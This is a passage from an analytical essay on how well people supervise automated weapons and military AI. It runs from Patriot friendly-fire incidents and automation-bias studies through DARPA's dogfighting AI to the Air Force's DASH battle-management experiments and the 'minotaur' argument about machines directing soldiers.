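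Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings and the Vincennes to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to such accidents. Hawley agrees up to a point, complaining that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most serious testing to the end, when it is too late to redesign the system. But the two differ in emphasis, which affects the remedy. Training could not have narrowed the missile profile that the Tornado matched, though an expert operator might have known that the profile was too broad and waited a few more seconds.

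### Experiments on trust and attention

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task somewhat similar to a Patriot crew's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

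People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is plausible, but switching isn't the same as automation bias, because some people switched in response to good advice. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

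In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This time they separated good advice from bad, using only rounds in which participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and AI background. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups often rejected.

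The result gives some support to Hawley's belief in training, but it can't show that training was the cause. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task. They scored 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

Other soldiers have tended to be distrustful. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. In Australian experiments, *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* found that AI inputs made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently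 because participants trusted their own perceptions.

Over-trust may still be a danger despite this result. Participants in the aircraft task looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before receiving any advice. The Patriot crew had only the machine's symbol, so it had no first opinion to defend. The advice in the aircraft task was also wrong about half the time, whereas a Patriot crew can go for weeks without seeing a mistake. That difference probably matters a great deal. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found significantly more automation bias among people whose aid was consistently accurate than among those whose aid varied in accuracy. People may therefore supervise a weapon less well when it is more reliable.

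A twelve-minute survey also cannot test vigilance. In the classic experiment, from the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Hawley adds that people who have been out of the control loop are slower to detect a problem and take over, and that pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls lose basic skills. He points out that the extreme situations in which a supervisor is most needed are hard to train for, even with the regular simulator sessions that people often propose as a remedy.

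### What changed after 2003

After White's death, the Air Force first withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It serves the same purpose as the standby rule without the same danger. The Army also added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, included cases like those of 2003 in its training, and began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry's findings, recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and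 giving the Tornado a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, Weapon Safe would have prevented that launch. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because by the British account that crew decided to fire. Requiring consent helps only if the person consenting has some basis for refusing, and the reforms stalled on training operators to have one. Hawley's team ran a successful trial of training built on hard cases and deliberate practice. Units bought the extra equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving soldiers on before they became proficient, although even a solid working standard takes several years to reach. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that a Patriot test had shown a need for operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like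 those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

The Army's changes therefore address only part of the problem he identified. His diagnosis also raises a difficulty for his own recommendation of much deeper training, because he considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" and is no longer sure what adequate training would mean. If people cannot stay alert for a rare failure, expertise will help them only after they notice it.

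Hawley would keep the automatic mode for attacks by large numbers of ballistic missiles, because they would overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot. False targets matter less when most of the objects in the sky are hostile, which supports his view. But the Defense Science Board expected Patriot crews in future wars to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, and some of the aircraft would presumably be friendly.

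Friendly aircraft are still at risk in crowded airspace. In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, as Toropin (2026) recalls in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. While the investigation was still open, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril* reported that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, though anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

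## Fighter pilots as commanders of autonomous aircraft

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began planning for fighter pilots who would direct several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit while their own jets flew themselves through dogfights. These pilots would have too much to do, whereas a Patriot crew can sit idle for hours.

### How the pilot became a battle manager

When DARPA (2014) asked industry for software to help people run complicated air operations, it listed pilots and battle managers as separate jobs. The distinction faded five years later, when the agency launched its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) describes pilots changing from aircraft operators into "mission battle commanders". By August 2020, Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who ran the programme, was calling the pilot a "battle manager" in DARPA announcements.

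The New Yorker brought the phrase to a wider public in January 2022, in an article that Automation Alley's *The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots* (2022) reproduces in part. The article credits DARPA's Strategic Technology Office with the idea that pilots will direct squads of uncrewed aircraft much as a football coach picks and positions players. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) reports an earlier DARPA version in which the coach is a combatant commander, which in American usage normally means a general or admiral responsible for a whole region. The comparison suits such a commander better than a pilot, because a coach watches the entire field from the sideline, while a pilot is in the fight and at risk of being shot down.

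DARPA's *ACE*, the programme's own description, says that a human "may" set the strategy for an engagement, select and rank the targets and choose the weapon, while the software handles the manoeuvring and the tactics of each engagement. If the pilot selects every target, the aircraft are semi-autonomous weapons in official American terms, no matter how capable the flight software is. But the description does not say that the pilot must select the targets.

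### Mosaic warfare

The coach comparison belongs to a broader DARPA concept called mosaic warfare. Tom Burns and Dan Patt, two leaders of the agency's Strategic Technology Office, coined the term. They complained that existing weapons resemble jigsaw pieces, each designed to fit one place in one picture. They wanted something more like tiles, with many cheap craft that a commander can recombine during a battle. Each craft would have one or two functions, such as carrying a sensor or a missile. In Magnuson's example, four F-16s facing four enemy fighters send four expendable drones ahead of them, each with different equipment. The enemy then has more to work out, and losing a drone matters less than losing a fighter.

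The friendly commander also has more to work out. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, propose to solve this with "human command and machine control". DARPA sponsored their study, and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, published it.

The commander begins by writing a task order, which sets out what she wants done, where, when, with what priority and at how much risk. She enters an estimate of the enemy's strength and picks the units she is willing to commit. The software then runs a kind of auction, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers with passengers. Units bid for each task, and closer or better-equipped units make stronger bids. The software combines the bids into several courses of action, each a complete plan with forces, tactics and movements, and the commander chooses one.

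A pilot commanding autonomous aircraft keeps more of the lethal decision when her orders are specific. If she orders an attack on a particular radar, she has chosen the target, but if she orders her forces to suppress air defences along a coast, the software and the units may choose most of the targets.

The think tank tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035, each comparing a mosaic force with a conventional one of roughly equal strength. In the hardest game, the mosaic teams reached their objectives and the conventional team did not. This is weak evidence about real forces, because the enemy followed a script, the mosaic teams had more people, and the games assumed that the communications, supplies and autonomous systems would all work.

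Each turn, the software offered the players three plans, each with a single score, and the players tended to focus on the scores. They asked for explanations of some of the stranger combinations of units, and the software couldn't always provide them, but the players generally accepted its plans "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this quick acceptance partly to how simple the game's version of the software was, but they also treat it as support for their hypothesis that commanders can learn to trust such a system.

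It is hard to know how much trust was involved, because a player who disliked all three plans could not write her own and had to change the task order and run the software again. The designers reasonably wanted to stop players from falling back on predictable tactics, but this restriction also made refusing a plan more work than accepting one. The extra work would be an even greater burden for a real commander short of time.

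### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA started with dogfights, although it expects them to be rare in future wars, because they have a clear aim and a measurable result, and because air forces already use dogfights to test new pilots and build trust in them. In a preliminary competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gunfights. Both finalists used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions repeatedly and receives a numerical reward for good results.

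*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for the teams. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The best trained by fighting earlier versions of itself.

In the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. Heron's program then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual reality headset. The program won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived those early passes only in the last fight, which he drew out by manoeuvring aggressively. Lockheed's program also beat a weapons-course graduate 5 to 0, according to the team's paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement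 Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), so Heron's win over Banger was probably not a fluke.

The simulation did favour the software. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the programs had "perfect state information", meaning that the simulation gave them the opponent's exact position and movement. A real fighter has to estimate these from imperfect sensors. Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot at JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, adds in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the contest needed a rack of computers that would not have fitted in a fighter. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing programs, points out that Heron won with head-on shots, which fighter pilots don't typically use, and that pilots don't typically train in virtual reality.

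Engineers can fix most of these problems, and have since fixed some. But the trials did not test supervision, because nobody was supervising the software. They showed that software could take over a job that DARPA wants to take away from pilots, but pilots did not try the new job of directing several aircraft at once. Every opponent was also a legitimate target, so the trials provide no evidence that the software can decide whether to start a fight when the other aircraft might be an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

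DARPA introduced a small part of that problem in early 2021, in simulated fights of two aircraft against one. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* (2021) reports that the simulations added a missile and restricted when the programs could fire, to keep them from hitting their own side.

### The X-62A

In December 2022, ACE's programs first flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the programs fought simulated opponents over Edwards Air Force Base in California and behaved somewhat differently than they had in simulation, as the team had expected.

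In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

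The Air Force would not say who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that Ryan Hefron, who had taken over the programme from Javorsek, told reporters the first flights were mainly about whether the AI could fly safely. The safety results are impressive. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles an hour, the two jets would have covered 2,000 feet in a little over a second. A safety pilot who waited until they were that close to reach for the switch would have been too late, so she had to judge each approach well in advance.

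She also had unusually good conditions for supervising. She sat in the only aircraft she was responsible for, and watching it was her main job. A battle manager would direct several aircraft and see most of them only as symbols on a display.

The dogfights also left out much of what makes air combat confusing. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose contributors include a test pilot, lists what the X-62A lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force has since partly addressed the lack of sensors in a test called HAVE HEAT, in which the X-62A's software used live infrared data to find and intercept crewed jets (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

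### Measuring a pilot's trust

A pilot can manage a battle only if she stops watching her own aircraft fly, so ACE tried to measure whether pilots would. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in an L-29, a small jet trainer. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the AI directed, so the AI seemed to the test pilot to be flying. Slides from a presentation hosted by NDIA, an American defence industry association, list what such work can record: heart rate, eye movements, skin conductance, how often the pilot takes over, and how much attention she gives to other tasks.

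In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues describe their result as the first objective, real-time measure of trust in realistic live flight. They acknowledge that the measure cannot yet distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little. This is a serious limitation because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would presumably have shown high trust in its system.

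The NDIA slides propose comparing the pilot's trust with a separate estimate of how reliable the AI has been in similar situations. The system could then warn a pilot who is more relaxed than that estimate justifies. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell tried a related system that calibrates where pilots direct their attention. Pilots performed better and trusted the aircraft more, and their workload fell. The improved performance is the most encouraging result, since more trust is good only if the aircraft is reliable.

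Ichaso doubts that the arrangement makes sense. He finds it hard to imagine a human "managing the air battle as a passenger" in a jet that an AI is flying. To win, the AI might have to turn so tightly that the pilot loses consciousness. Someone would have to decide beforehand whether the AI may then fire without her, and who would command the rest of the formation. Ichaso thinks it more likely that pilots will keep flying, with software to warn and advise them. His objection is weaker if the uncrewed aircraft do the dogfighting and the pilot stays well behind them, which is closer to what the Air Force is now building.

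### How many aircraft one person can direct

Roboticists at Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out in the early 2000s to estimate how many machines one person can run:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a machine alone before it stops performing acceptably. Interaction time is how long she needs to deal with it when it needs attention. If a drone searches a road for 200 seconds before it finds a truck, and the operator takes 50 seconds to decide whether to attack, she can deal with four other drones while the first one searches (200 ÷ 50 = 4), so she can run five in total.

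This assumes that each drone gets her attention as soon as it needs it. M. L. Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk experiment, and her colleagues added the time that machines spend waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that they need her:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each drone waits 50 seconds on average, the answer falls from five to three. The table shows the results of both formulas, rounded down, for invented times in seconds.

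| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolling an empty sea | 600 | 30 | 30 | 21 | 11 |
| Searching a road for trucks | 200 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 3 |
| Fighting enemy aircraft | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 1 |

A pilot who sets out with eleven drones may therefore be able to supervise only one when the fighting starts. In a 2008 simulation study, Cummings and P. J. Mitchell found that accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. The number still fell by 36% with a highly automated design that called on the operator only for exceptions.

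The formula uses averages, so it is too optimistic when several drones find something at once. It also treats all interactions alike, although a wrong decision about a truck does far more harm than a late change of course.

Neglect time depends partly on how well the aircraft flies, which ACE set out to improve, and partly on what it may do without the operator's approval. If the commander lets the drones attack trucks on their own, each might need the operator only once an hour. Neglect time would then rise to 3,600 seconds, and the first formula would give a fan-out of 73 instead of five. With the same software, the operator could run more drones because she would no longer decide which trucks to attack. A force under pressure to put more drones in the air will find this an easy change to make.

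### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA had tried larger numbers of uncrewed vehicles before ACE's programs flew the X-62A. BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* describes an April 2019 demonstration in which two fighter pilots planned a strike with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles, or seven per pilot, while engaging enemy aircraft. DARPA's OFFSET program aimed to give small infantry units swarms of more than 250 air and ground robots for fighting in cities.

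In OFFSET's last field exercise, at the Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021, one swarm commander supervised about a hundred robots of several kinds. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. The estimate frequently exceeded their threshold for overload, generally for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions.

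A hundred robots is far more than one commander could control individually, according to the fan-out formula. This commander gave each task, such as surveying a building, to a whole group, and the software worked out what each robot should do. For a swarm like this, the formula makes more sense if it counts groups instead of robots.

Adams and her colleagues concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of this size on realistic missions. That conclusion seems fair for searching and surveying, where a few minutes of overload may only slow the work. But the robots carried no live weapons, so the commander never had to judge whether to kill someone. In combat, a few minutes of overload could last longer than the engagement, and the commander could miss the chance to make that decision.

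### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is building uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters. Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force planned a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had arrived at 1,000 by assuming two for each of 500 crewed fighters. Two is cautious compared with OFFSET's hundred, but in the invented dogfight above, the pilot could supervise only one after allowing for waiting time.

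General Atomics flew the first of the new aircraft, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, and Anduril followed with its YFQ-44A at the end of October. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous, meaning they will manoeuvre by themselves but take direction from crewed fighters. A pilot might tell one to search ahead of the formation and another to follow a contact, without steering either. In October 2025, General Atomics and its partners tested this arrangement over Nevada with an older drone, the MQ-20, which an F-22 pilot commanded from a tablet in the cockpit.

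Tapping at a tablet takes time that a pilot in combat may not have. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's innovation unit is running a contest for ways to control drones in plain language, and that a new DARPA project, DICE, aims to let machines form teams and coordinate on their own. Plain-language control would shorten each interaction, and coordination among the machines would reduce how many the pilot needs. But if the machines assign attacks among themselves, a pilot who wants to stop one may first have to find out which aircraft is making it.

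American descriptions of these aircraft generally leave the decision to fire with a human. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) describes them as additions to crewed fighters, with a human in the loop. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental forerunner, is meant to identify and evaluate threats but attack only after "human sign-off", according to *A.I. Brings the Robot Wingman to Aerial Combat*. But unless the pilot can check the aircraft's findings against another sensor, she has to rely on them, much as a Patriot crew relies on a symbol on a screen.

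At least one senior official has viewed human approval as a requirement that could be dropped. After flying in the X-62A in May 2024, then Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he would trust its AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He had seen the AI fly well, but that did not show it could tell a fighter from an airliner.

The person who approves a shot also need not be the fighter pilot. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28, a Boeing drone built for the same wingman role, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, the crew of an F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target, but the authority to fire came from an E-7A, a radar aircraft whose crew normally directs other aircraft. Everyone involved knew beforehand that the target was a drone sent up for them to shoot down. Splitting the work spares the pilot some of the load that fan-out measures and gives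 the lethal decision to people who are not evading missiles, but it depends on a working link between three aircraft. Software may also take over some of the controllers' work. Semafor's *US fighter pilots test taking directions from AI for the first time* describes an American trial of an AI "air battle manager" in August 2025.

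## AI that advises or replaces air battle managers

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that proposes decisions to air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a radar picture. The series of experiments is called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software companies and an Air Force coding team spend up to two weeks in Las Vegas building tools, and battle managers try them in simulated battles.

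### Splitting the job into decisions

The experiments use the Transformational Model, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model divides command and control into 52 decisions and sets out the information each one needs. Thirteen of these decisions make up battle management, and each decision feeds into the next.

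Suppose an enemy air defence radar switches on near the route of a planned strike. "Perceive actionable entity" is the decision about what to do with the radar, such as destroying it, jamming it or leaving it alone. "Match effectors" picks the means of doing it, perhaps a missile from a particular fighter. "Generate battle courses of action" builds complete plans around that choice, with a route, a time, escorts and a tanker to refuel the fighter.

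| Round | Date | Decision tested | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Crews with software decided seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | July 2025 | Match effectors | Software answered in under ten seconds, with about 30 times as many options |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |
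| MASH | May 2026 | All three in sequence | One crew went from one task an hour to five or six |

Dividing the job this way lets a company write a small program for a single decision, and the Air Force can later replace that program with a better one. Zall wants software to do most of the calculation so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. But calculation and moral judgment are hard to separate. The first decision for which the Air Force tried out software was working out which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable", according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account. Whether an attack is permissible is a legal and moral question.

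### Fast plans and cloudy weather

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley reports that the software made errors at about the same rate as people. Part of the sevenfold gain in speed may have come from practice, because the crews used the software second.

In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley again describes the software's accuracy in DASH 2 as on par with people's. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

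Accounts of DASH 2 differ on how much faster the software was than people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said it was 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the software answered a problem 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) instead compares the time per plan, which makes the software 400 times faster.

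Claude's more important point was that some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so the weapon might miss, but the plan does not look absurd. To notice the problem, someone has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is there.

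A better algorithm alone might not have caught such a mistake. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, said that software had made some bad decisions because the Air Force had not given it any weather data. People consider the weather without being told to. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better, but he still wanted a human to check that plans were viable and make the decision.

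### Testing the 97%

British battle managers joined Americans and Canadians in DASH 3. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

People and software had made errors at similar rates in the two earlier rounds. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for the sudden gap. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants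 also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew.

Ohlund pointed out that the scenario was new to the software too. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people often forgot or misremembered them under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget". That advantage would carry over to a real war. But the company behind the 97% figure had prepared the documents for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The software's time of under a minute apparently excludes this human work.

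Quoting only the best tool's result also makes the software look better than it is. If several equally good tools are tested, one will come first by luck. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. The Air Force has a reason to care about the best result, since it uses the experiments to write requirements for future software and wants to know what is achievable, but a battle manager with a typical tool should expect worse results.

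The Air Force also judged the plans itself. If the judges knew which plans came from software, their hopes for the programme could have affected the scores. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields and delays themselves. DASH 3 may therefore not have tested for the kind of mistake that Claude described.

The result is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat overloaded people working outside their specialty, but much weaker evidence of how it would compare with experienced air battle managers working on an air problem with their own equipment. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

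### Three minutes for 300 options

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is roughly 300 options per problem, and a battle manager who handles all 20 problems has three minutes for each:

*time per option = 180 seconds ÷ options examined*

| Options examined | Time for each | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6 seconds | 100% |
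| 10 | 18 seconds | 3% |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 1% |

Four people splitting the 300 options would have only 2.4 seconds for each. Many options are probably slight variations on one another, so nobody needs to read them all. But a battle manager who reads only the top few depends heavily on the order of the list.

According to Ohlund's statement in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the software ranked its options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A commander states intent in words, but a ranking needs numbers or something that does their job. Suppose a tool uses this invented formula:

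*score = chance of success − weight × chance of losing an aircraft*

Suppose Plan A has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of losing an aircraft, and Plan B has a 75% chance of success and a 2% chance of losing one. Software scores each plan by multiplying the chance of loss by a weight and subtracting the result from the chance of success. Plan A scores higher with a weight of 1 (0.80 to 0.73), but Plan B scores higher with a weight of 3 (0.69 to 0.60). The weight reflects how much risk the commander will accept for success, but a battle manager who sees only the ranked list doesn't know the weight. If a software company sets it while translating the commander's guidance, the company's staff have made part of the commander's decision.

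A person choosing between plans can still catch bad ones if she has the knowledge to recognise them. The DASH 2 scenario included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. He thought this made the software more necessary, because it suggested options he would not have considered. The software helps him most with those options, but his lack of training also makes them the hardest for him to check.

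She can also use information the software doesn't have, such as a radio call about a hospital ship that has just changed course, and she can rewrite a plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the software's answers as "80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. Being able to rewrite plans gave her more control than players had in the mosaic warfare games, where they could not write their own.

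The published scores measure how good the software's plans were and how quickly people worked with them. A more useful measure of human supervision would be how often people rejected an unworkable plan. Better software could make such plans harder to catch. If a tool is right 97% of the time, a battle manager sees about one bad plan in 33 and, like a Patriot crew, may stop looking for it.

### Linking the decisions

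In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in an experiment called MASH. Each simulation used three tools from different teams, with one tool's output becoming the next one's input, so mistakes can build up. If each tool is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97% each, the figure is 91%. People can check each result before passing it on, but this uses up some of the time the tools save.

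*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Some of this improvement presumably came from a week's practice. At the new rate, the team had about ten minutes per task, which is enough to check a few plans properly. Battle managers will have less time for each task if their commanders give them more tasks.

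Ohlund says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack and instead prepares options for the general who does. He wants software to produce the "highest quality menu of decisions" for that commander. If the software considers 300 options and the battle manager forwards the top three, the general chooses from 1% of them, and the people who might know what the other 297 were have had little time to review them.

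The Air Force announced the results of another DASH round in September 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a crew led by a Space Force officer and a scenario in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Changing the rules is a useful test because a plan that was permissible when the software ranked it may be forbidden by the time someone approves it. The announcement gives no performance scores. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which will make it harder to score whether a plan is "viable".

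### Starsage

In August 2025 the Air Force and Navy tested software as an air battle manager. Pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s talked to Starsage, a system made by the American company Raft. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes two exchanges. When the pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. When they later asked about threats, it described a single group of five enemy aircraft.

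The aircraft were real, but Starsage's sensor feed was simulated. A human battle manager monitored every scenario, and pilots could have Starsage call one if they wanted human direction. In both exchanges, Starsage gave the pilots information and left them to decide what to do with it. Air battle managers also decide where to send fighters, which neither exchange tested.

Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, claims that Starsage cuts decision time from minutes to seconds and improves accuracy. She also sees an advantage in giving each pilot a separate agent, since a human battle manager has to serve several pilots at once. Separate agents would reduce waiting, but a shared battle manager can also keep two pilots from chasing the same target, and the agents would need another way to do this.

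Mishra claims that the technology would have prevented the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. Investigators found that the helicopter's crew never heard an instruction to pass behind the airliner, because another transmission blocked it. A system that spoke over the same radio could have been blocked too, although it might have warned the airliner's pilots, whom nobody had told about the helicopter.

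Raft had also taken part in DASH 1. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* reports the company's claim that Starsage identified and responded to hostile formations with 99% success in under two seconds. The Air Force said the tools in that round made errors on par with people's. Both could be true, since the Air Force was describing all the tools together and spotting a hostile formation is only part of the task it set.

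### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre calls a team of people and machines with a human in charge a "centaur", after the mythical creature with a man's head and torso on a horse's body. A pilot directing drones is one example. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) predict that many future teams will instead be "minotaurs", named after the creature with a bull's head on a man's body. In these teams, machines direct people, who do the physical work.

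Sparrow and Henschke argue that an army that wants to automate will find it easier to replace the people who make decisions than the people who carry them out. Software has become good at planning and ranking targets, while robots still struggle to walk through mud, clear a building or load a gun. Sparrow and Henschke point to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and from where. They expect the same in war because faster battles leave less time for human decisions, and because forces that let machines choose targets will tend to win.

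Sparrow and Henschke argue that a machine's advice gradually takes on the force of an order, even if nobody tells soldiers to obey it. People tend to over-trust a reliable system, and one with more sensors may really have better information than they do, so a soldier who overrules it puts her comrades at risk. Scharre uses C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as a model centaur, a team in which the human directs the machine. Sparrow and Henschke suspect it is already a minotaur, in which the machine directs the human, because the operator who authorises each engagement is unlikely to contradict the machine.

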